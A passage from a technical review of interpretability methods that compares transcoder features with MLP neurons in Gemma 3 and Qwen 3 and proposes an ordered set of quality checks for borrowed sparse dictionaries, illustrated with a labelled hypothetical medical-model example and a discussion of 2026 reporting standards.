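| Gemma 3 1B, small L0 | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B, small L0 | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B, small L0 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B, small L0 | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 3.8% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% | 7.1% | 51% |
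| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 9.4% | 55% |

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as the other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they account for over half of all activations in late layers. On the stricter threshold, this holds for only seven of the 13 transcoders, so "around half, with wide variation" would be a safer summary. In traced circuits, neuron features made up about 40% or more of the features in the last third of the layers, but at most a third in the early layers. A user who labels a late-layer feature in a circuit is therefore often labelling a neuron that the model already had.

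### Are the other features tied to the original layer?

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue from three kinds of evidence that the remaining features are much more loosely connected to the MLP.

One test compares the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which describe how a small change in each input entry affects each output entry. Two functions can give the same output for an input and still respond differently when it changes slightly, so a low FVU doesn't guarantee similar Jacobians. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the other features alone reached only about 0.05. Other late layers gave similar results, except the last few.

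They also trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their seed, and looked for features that matched on both encoder and decoder. In transcoders with about 262,000 features, 12,600 of the 14,200 neuron features (89%) had a match in the other run, compared with only about 3% of the remaining features. Making the dictionary four times wider raised the number of matched features only from 20,400 to 22,000.

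Finally, they measured how far each encoder row had moved from its random starting direction. In a TopK transcoder, neuron features ended almost perpendicular to their starting directions. The other features had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs, so many still pointed partly the same way. Training lasted only about 490 million tokens, and a longer run might have moved them further.

The evidence from seeds and starting directions is much weaker for JumpReLU transcoders, the type used in Gemma Scope 2. A JumpReLU transcoder of the same width had about 13,000 neuron features but 67,000 features that recurred across seeds, so at least 80% of the recurring features were not neuron features. Most of its live features had also moved well away from their starting directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge these recurring features but do not explain them. Their Jacobian comparison covers only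 JumpReLU transcoders, so no type of transcoder has all three kinds of evidence against its non-neuron features.

An experiment on addition in Llama 3.1 8B also leaves the question open. Switching off 87 features related to addition cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Switching off only the 63 that most resembled neurons cut it to 75.2%, and switching off only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But accuracy fell much further with all 87 off than with only the 63 off, so the 24 may matter when the others are off.

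### Neurons as a replacement for transcoders

If so many features are neurons, users might be able to trace circuits with the neurons themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the few dozen strongest neurons for each token and set the rest to zero, which gave an FVU above 1 on Gemma 3 4B. They then trained a linear correction to each layer's output. Across the models they tested, the corrected neurons changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, as measured by KL.

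The neurons still had a higher FVU than the transcoders with this simple correction. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's behaviour. However, the comparison favours the neurons because their correction was trained directly to lower KL. The transcoders weren't, and Karvonen's results for SAEs suggest that even a short fine-tune on KL would have helped them. The result shows that neurons are a strong baseline, but not that they would beat transcoders given the same extra training.

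Results on other measures were mixed. The best single neuron had a higher average AUROC than the best transcoder feature across Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 classification tasks in all eight models tested, by 0.01 to 0.07. At an L0 of about 10 to 100 per layer, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

Transcoders do better than neurons on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", against text with only one of the two words. For each pair, they chose the best single feature or neuron from the first six layers and checked whether its strongest example contained the pair. On Gemma 3 4B, the example contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for Gemma Scope features and 0.0% for neurons. A classifier could still separate the texts well using a few neurons, so its accuracy alone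 would have hidden this difference.

This advantage depends on how the supplier trained the transcoder. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder, 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 0.6% for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's own transcoders had features that fired only on "red". Each feature's decoder direction was roughly a weighted sum of about four neurons' directions. The Gemma Scope graph for the same prompt contained only neuron features at that layer. One of them mixed "red" with "transparent", as did the neuron it matched.

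### A popular Qwen set without quality figures

In a footnote, Shabalin and Piotrowski call the transcoders for Qwen 3 4B "weak". The published set for that model is the most downloaded in the Qwen-3 collection, and Piotrowski is one of its suppliers. However, the footnote may refer to a different transcoder, because the accompanying figure shows a TopK transcoder with 256,000 features, whereas the published one has 163,840 and is not TopK.

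The suppliers' public descriptions don't show how good the transcoders are. In 2025, mwhanna's model card for *qwen3-4b-transcoders* contained only the licence. Neuronpedia lists the number of features, the attachment point and a context size of 8,192 tokens, but no measure of quality. Neither Hanna and colleagues nor Hanna and Ameisen give reconstruction figures.

Replacement scores are available for two larger models in the collection. The table shows the medians that Shabalin and Piotrowski found on short passages from the Pile.

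| Transcoders | Layers | L0 at two-thirds depth | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 45 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 47 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 47 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 41 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36 | 44 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40 | 56 | 0.40 |

For Gemma, the score falls as the number of layers rises, probably because each layer can introduce error. Depth doesn't explain Qwen 14B's score of 0.40, since Gemma 3 12B has more layers and scores higher with fewer active features. A score of 0.40 means that 60% of the influence starts in error terms. Hanna and Ameisen found their clearest planning circuits in this model. Their interventions don't depend on the score, but their graphs may have left much of the influence unexplained.

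Some users have measured transcoder quality themselves. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared replacement models built with Qwen-3 transcoders to the originals at four model sizes, using 50 prompts per size for each stage of its task. For the 0.6B model, the most likely next token was the same 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes that transcoder quality can't explain why it found no circuit of a certain kind in that model, but this goes too far, because a replacement model can predict the same token as the original without reproducing its circuit.

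### Checks for transcoders

To test output agreement, a user runs their own prompts through the original model and through the replacement model without error terms, then compares the predictions. Fifty prompts are enough to find a serious fault but not to certify a transcoder set, because even if all 50 predictions match, the true agreement rate could be as low as 94%.

KL is worth measuring too, because transcoders with similar FVU can have very different effects on the model's output. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski report an FVU of 0.156 and a KL of 4.59 for a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder, compared with 0.166 and 0.77 for one of their own. The FVU figures are not strictly comparable, because the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder predicts the output after an extra normalisation step. This step may also contribute to its higher KL.

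Users need to measure the error share on the graphs they plan to interpret, because an average over other prompts can hide a local failure. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed one fact in a model's weights and kept the transcoder trained on the original model. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about related facts, neither score changed much. Training the transcoder further on general text from the edited model did not restore the replacement score. A user who tested the transcoder only on ordinary text, or looked only at completeness, could have missed the problem.

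Comparing features with neurons takes little computing power because the cosines depend only on the weights. If a feature in the circuit closely matches a neuron, the user can check whether the neuron fires on the same text and whether switching it off has the same effect. A feature with no matching neuron may still be real, as the word pairs show, but it needs other support, such as an intervention or a match in a second training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski also advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below four, which seems to mean fewer than four features per neuron. One of the Llama 3.1 8B transcoders they tested has 32,768 features for 14,336 neurons, or about 2.3 per neuron.

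All these measurements are more useful when reported for each layer. When Zhuo and colleagues gave each layer the same number of active features, FVU was 5–12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. A reader could not tell from the average of 27.6% that a circuit's middle steps were the least reliable. Replacing one MLP at a time shows which layers change the predictions most, and adding up the influence of the error terms in each layer shows where a particular graph has gaps. If the gaps are in the layers where an intermediate step would be expected, its absence from the graph is not evidence that the model skips it.

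## Which check comes first: the rival answers and a worked example

Researchers disagree about which property of a dictionary matters most, and so about which check a user with little time should run first. None of the works below gives an order of checks for borrowed dictionaries, but each treats one property as a condition for trusting the rest.

### Four candidates for the first check

The argument for checking reconstruction first is that a dictionary can't explain information it has lost. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used this order with MedGemma-4B, Google's medical model for text and images. They ran a Gemma Scope 2 SAE on 100 medical and 100 general prompts and found an explained variance of 0.997 on both. They took this as confirmation that the SAE remained valid for the fine-tuned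 model, then studied the SAE's features.

Song and colleagues prioritize stability because, they argue, findings about features can build on one another only if independent training runs reliably produce equivalent features. They also found that more consistent features had more similar written descriptions.

Korznikov and colleagues put controls first. In their view, a good score is evidence of real learning only if it clearly beats the score of a partly random dictionary.

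The fourth answer is to start with the user's purpose. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and warns that a feature's meaning may not carry over to other text. For example, if every doctor in the training text is a man, a unit that responds to "doctor" looks the same as one that responds to "man", and the user can tell them apart only with text that separates the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable when the user already knows which concept to look for. The first check may therefore be whether the user needs a dictionary at all.

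### What the disagreement is about

Much of the dispute depends on whether a dictionary has to recover the units a model really uses or only has to be useful. Instability is a serious fault if the dictionary has to recover real units, because two different lists can't both be the complete list. If it only has to be useful, the user can test a feature directly, like any other detector. Barez and colleagues recommend presenting SAE features as one workable approximation among several. On that view, "this feature detects uncertainty in our transcripts" can be true even if "the model has a feature for uncertainty" is false.

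The four answers also differ in how far a supplier's test can replace the user's own. A supplier can measure stability and run the frozen baselines once for everyone who uses the dictionary on the same model. Reconstruction depends partly on the user's text, and fitness for a purpose depends almost entirely on it.

All four answers assume that the user has the right file and has loaded it correctly, so identity has to come before any of them. For the rest, cost matters as well as importance. Suppose either of two independent checks could end a project. Check A costs c_A and fails with probability p_A, and likewise for B. Running A first has an expected cost of:

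c_A + (1 − p_A) × c_B

This is lower than the expected time with B first whenever p_A ÷ c_A exceeds p_B ÷ c_B. For example, a half-day check that fails 10% of the time scores 0.2 per day, while a five-day check that fails 40% of the time scores 0.08. The half-day check should go first, even though it is less likely to find a problem.

### A medical chat model and an "uncertainty" feature

A hypothetical laboratory has fine-tuned the 4B chat version of Gemma 3 on medical conversations. It downloads a Gemma Scope 2 SAE for the residual stream at layer 17 and finds a feature, U, with the public label "expressions of uncertainty". The laboratory wants to claim that U signals when its model is uncertain. The laboratory's results below are invented, as are any costs without a named source.

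The laboratory first has to decide what "uncertain" means. It could refer to a patient's doubts, hedging words in the model's answer, or the model giving different answers to the same question. The laboratory chooses the last meaning. It will ask each question ten times and count the model as uncertain if fewer than seven answers agree. It writes down this definition before looking at U.

| Step | Data needed | Rough cost | What failure looks like | Stop? |
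|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and loading | Configuration file, model records, 100,000 tokens of ordinary text | Half a day | L0 or error far from the supplier's figures, or details nobody can confirm | Yes, until someone finds the cause |
| Reconstruction | 400,000 tokens of the laboratory's conversations | Under an hour | Much higher error than on ordinary text | Yes if FVU is near 1; otherwise limit the claim |
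| Silent features | A million tokens of the same conversations | An hour | U never fires | Stop using U, but keep the dictionary |
| Controls | 1,000 questions with ten answers each | Three days, mostly checking labels | A simpler method explains the result | Yes, for this claim |
| Stability | Text like the supplier's, three new seeds | 36 hours of computing or more | No similar feature in any run | Only for claims about the model's own features |
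| Ablation | 200 unused questions and some unrelated tasks | Half a day | Comparable features have the same effect | Drop the causal claim |

### From the file to the feature

Identity errors occur in published work on this combination of tools. Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 family, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* states, but Sadanandan and Behzadan's appendix gives Gemma 2 as the model behind its SAEs. Their companion paper, *PSF-Med* (2026), also describes MedGemma-4B as built on Gemma 2, which has no 4B version. Sadanandan and Behzadan probably loaded suitable files but described them wrongly, since the first paper's reference list includes the repository for the 4B chat model. A reader who relied on the description would look for the wrong dictionary.

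The encoder's arithmetic also belongs in this step. Some training libraries subtract the decoder's constant c from the activation before encoding it:

z = f(E(x − c) + b)

If a user leaves out the subtraction, every feature's score shifts by a fixed amount, and some features fire too often or not at all. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* sets a good example. It ran each public SAE on the model named on its card, used the arithmetic of the library that trained the SAE, and recorded the exact revision of every model, SAE, tokenizer, dataset and library.

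The laboratory first tests the SAE on the original Gemma 3 chat model. It measures an L0 of 52, close to the 50 in the configuration file, so it moves on to reconstruction.

A single figure for explained variance can mislead at this point. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few entries of the activation are enormous on some tokens. Most of the variance then lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). A dictionary that rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly gets an excellent score, however badly it rebuilds everything else. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then:

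FVU outside PC1 ≈ FVU ÷ (1 − w)

Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. In Google's published Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, the median error outside PC1 was 2.1 times the total error. The explained variance of 0.997 for MedGemma may therefore be less impressive than it looks. If PC1 accounted for about 99% of the variance in those measurements, 0.997 would be consistent with an error outside PC1 as large as Qwen's. Sadanandan and Behzadan showed that their result was significantly above 0.95, but that threshold has no theoretical basis.

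The laboratory measures FVU with and without PC1.

| Model and text (illustrative) | FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary text | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Original model, medical conversations | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, medical conversations | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Changing the text did more harm than the fine-tuning. There is no accepted threshold for deciding whether 0.36 is too high. The laboratory can continue, but it can't treat the absence of a feature as evidence that the model lacks the concept. These measurements are quick. Delisle and Tan's recorded evaluations of simple baselines and of the model's loss with SAE reconstructions took about 2–28 minutes per model.

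Next, the laboratory counts how often U fires in a million tokens of medical conversation. It fires on 2,400 of them, compared with 4,000 per million in ordinary text, so the laboratory can test it. If U had not fired on any of them, its true rate would probably be below three per million tokens, and the laboratory would need to look for another feature.

### Does U detect uncertainty or hedging?

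The controls are the most important step for this claim. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 produce inconsistent answers. The laboratory trains a linear probe on half of the questions and tests every method on the other half. It also prepares a harder test of 150 uncertain and 150 consistent questions whose answers contain equal numbers of hedging words such as "may" and "possibly". For comparison, it picks 99 random features that fire about as often as U.

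| Method (illustrative AUROC) | All test questions | Matched for hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Feature U | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Best of 99 random features | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Number of hedging words | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe | 0.86 | 0.80 |

U beats all 99 random features, so chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.01). But it does little better than counting hedging words, and its score falls to 0.61 when hedging is equal in both groups. With 150 questions in each group, the sampling error is about ±0.06, so the remaining signal is real but weak. If the laboratory says that U signals uncertainty, it must now add that U mostly responds to hedging. If it only needed a detector, it could stop here and use the probe.

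### Stability before ablation

It may be worth checking stability before ablation, even though ablation takes less work, because an unstable feature can look very important in an ablation test. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one from the SAE's reconstruction. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, 43 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

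They trace this to PC1, which several features can rebuild together. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0), and two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both fire at strength 5. Their second entries cancel, so they add up to (8, 0). Removing the first feature leaves (4, −3). The model now receives an error of −3 in a direction unrelated to either feature's apparent function. Another training run could use a different pair to produce the same (8, 0). In four models that Delisle and Tan tested, removing only the part of a feature outside PC1 caused 88–100% of the damage.

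The pattern was the opposite in the two Gemma 2 models, where 87% and 92% of the top features had a match, so the laboratory can't assume that its Gemma 3 SAE has this problem. It can check U in seconds by comparing U's decoder direction with PC1. When Delisle and Tan excluded features whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01, 77.5–96% of the top 50 had a match. U's squared cosine is 0.001, well below that limit.

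A full test requires new training runs, each taking twelve hours or more on Korznikov and colleagues' figures, unless the supplier has published extra seeds for the same setting. Training on less text isn't a safe way to save money. In one comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.756 on one-feature probing, not far below the 0.805 of an SAE trained on 500 million. But very few features match after so little training, so failing to find a partner for U would prove nothing.

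The laboratory finds a match for U in two of its three runs. That result is consistent with a true reappearance probability from 9% to 99%, so it doesn't support a strong claim either way. A laboratory that lacks the resources to retrain could check PC1, go on to ablation and report stability as unmeasured.

### What switching U off shows

Barez and colleagues suggest three questions for a causal test. Necessity asks whether removing the feature removes the behaviour, and sufficiency asks whether the feature alone produces it. Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on a list of behaviours that includes it:

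specificity = |effect on target| ÷ Σ |effects on all listed behaviours|

The laboratory switches U off on 200 unused questions, at every token where it fires. This reduces hedging words by 30%, compared with 3% when it switches off random features that change the activation by a similar amount. Answer length changes by 6% and the number of drug names by 4%. Dividing the change in hedging by the sum of all three changes gives a specificity of 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. This score depends on which behaviours the laboratory includes, and there is no accepted pass mark. The share of questions with inconsistent answers hardly changes, from 31% to 30%.

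The laboratory can now claim that, in this dictionary, U responds mainly to hedging and contributes to it. It has no evidence that U affects how consistent the answers are. The difference could matter to patients, because suppressing U would make the model sound more confident without making it more reliable.

Sadanandan and Behzadan's causal test shows why comparison features need to be chosen carefully. Rewording "Is there pleural effusion?" as "Is pleural fluid present?" flipped the model's answer and changed the feature they studied. Reversing that feature's change recovered 28% of the shift in the model's preference for "yes", compared with an average of 8% for ten other features. But they had chosen those ten for barely changing between the two wordings, so reversing their changes was a much smaller intervention. The test also covered only one case, and they present it as a case study.

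### Discovery, monitoring and circuit tracing

Someone who wants to discover unexpected concepts has no named feature to test at the start. After checking identity and reconstruction, they can look through the features and list candidates. They then run controls on new data, with random directions mixed in. The stability check can wait if the discovery is a pattern in the data that others can confirm without the dictionary, but it has to come earlier if the discovery is about how many features the model has for something.

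For monitoring, the user should compare the feature with a probe immediately after the identity check. If the probe is better on new kinds of text, the user can skip the remaining steps and avoid depending on a dictionary. If the feature is better, the user can skip the stability test, but should repeat the first three steps and the accuracy test after every update to the monitored model.

For circuit tracing, the user first checks reconstruction at each layer, then the share of error in the particular graph, before interpreting the features. Next, the user tests the proposed path with interventions. The user can then limit the resource-intensive stability test to the few features that the explanation depends on.

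### Three standards proposed in 2026

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn them into guidelines. One of their precedents is MIAME, which lists the minimum information biologists must report about a microarray experiment (a test of many genes' activity at once) so that others can interpret and repeat it. Most of the paper's sample guidelines are general, such as testing on random models or checking several SAE seeds, and it doesn't offer a finished standard.

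Their most useful illustration is an imaginary audit of a model that identifies possible heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The auditors record the exact model, code and data, and reproduce the main results. They then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they measure the gap between the scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect. The auditors reject the study's conclusion for clinical use. The hypothetical laboratory nearly made a similar mistake by treating a measure of hedging as a measure of uncertainty.

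Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on the argument that leads from an experiment to a conclusion. They would require authors to:

1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal
2. name the strategy that supports it
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section
4. test each core assumption, or say what would count against it
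5. explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed

For SAEs, they identify four usual assumptions: that the dictionary recovers the model's real features, that those features can't be split further, that each has one meaning, and that the dictionary includes all the causally relevant ones. Steering or ablation can show that a feature affects the output without testing any of these assumptions. The claim that U affects hedging depends very little on them, while the claim that U is the model's representation of uncertainty depends on nearly all of them.

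Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in ten papers they examined or in a larger set of 30. The larger set is weak evidence because its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. The ten papers are better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose them deliberately and one person coded them. The disclosure rule seems reasonable even if the omission is less common than these counts suggest.

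The appendix to Korznikov and colleagues' paper has the most specific of the three standards. Under it, anyone who introduces a new SAE design should train all three frozen baselines on the same data with the same settings, and score the baselines on every measure used to support the design. They should use several seeds where possible and report the gap on each measure separately, without combining the gaps into a single pass-or-fail result.

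A user could apply all three standards, because the frozen baselines test a dictionary, the disclosure rule tests an argument, and the audit tests a whole study. Only the audit would be likely to catch a wrong model name. The disclosure rule requires almost nothing but time, while running three baselines with three seeds each would take about 108 hours of computing at the reported speed.

### Who should do what

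Suppliers should run the tests that require training, because they already have the text, settings and code. Testing every dictionary in a large suite this way would be too expensive. With 400 dictionaries, one set of frozen baselines for each would take about 14,400 hours. A supplier could test a few representative settings and state which ones. It should also publish a release card with each dictionary, stating:

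- the file name, revision code, licence and a record of changes
- the exact model and revision, the layer and how the supplier numbers layers, and the point of attachment
- the activation function, any thresholds, the input scaling, and whether the encoder subtracts a constant
- the training text, number of tokens, passage length, chat format and excluded tokens
- the number of features, the L0, and the number of live features with the amount of text tested
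- the FVU with and without PC1, and the model's loss normally, with the dictionary and with the layer zeroed, all on a named test set
- the results across seeds, with the matching rule
- the scores of the frozen baselines
- known failures, and "not measured" wherever the supplier hasn't run a test

A short test passage with the expected values of a few features would also help. Users could run it in a minute and find most loading mistakes before doing anything else.

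Users have to confirm the file's identity, measure reconstruction on their own text and run the controls for their claim. Their papers should give the dictionary's full name and revision, and list any checks they skipped.

An independent tester could compare suppliers under the same conditions and publish the failures, as the antibody consortium does. The computing time for basic measurements would be manageable. If each dictionary took 2–28 minutes, a suite of 400 would take 13–187 hours. The tester could also retrain a sample of dictionaries to check the suppliers' stability figures.

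Journals and conferences can reject papers that don't identify the dictionary or don't include a control for a named feature. NeurIPS already asks authors whether they have documented any new models or datasets. Korznikov and colleagues answered yes, explaining that they would release their trained SAEs with full instructions later. A reviewer who saw only the "yes" might not realise that the files weren't available yet.

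### Do checklists give false assurance?

A completed checklist can make a weak study look sound. Sadanandan and Behzadan could truthfully have ticked a box saying they had validated the SAE on their model, even though their paper named the wrong model family. Authors may also do only what the checklist requires, and reviewers may stop looking for problems it doesn't include.

Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should set minimum requirements and be only one part of an evaluation. They accept that a study can pass an audit and still be wrong. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers distinguish serious statements of assumptions from empty ones. Both replies rely on careful reviewers, so the objection is strongest where reviewers are short of time. The software that Lan and colleagues tried out has a similar limit. It uses a language model to look for evidence of ten good practices in a written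 explanation, and it found eight in a test example. It can detect that a paper never mentions other seeds, but not that a reported result is false.

The danger is smaller if authors enter measurements on the form instead of ticking boxes, and can answer "not measured". An author can tick "reconstruction validated" after almost any test. An entry such as "FVU outside PC1: 0.36 on medical conversations" is specific enough for a reviewer to question and another laboratory to reproduce.
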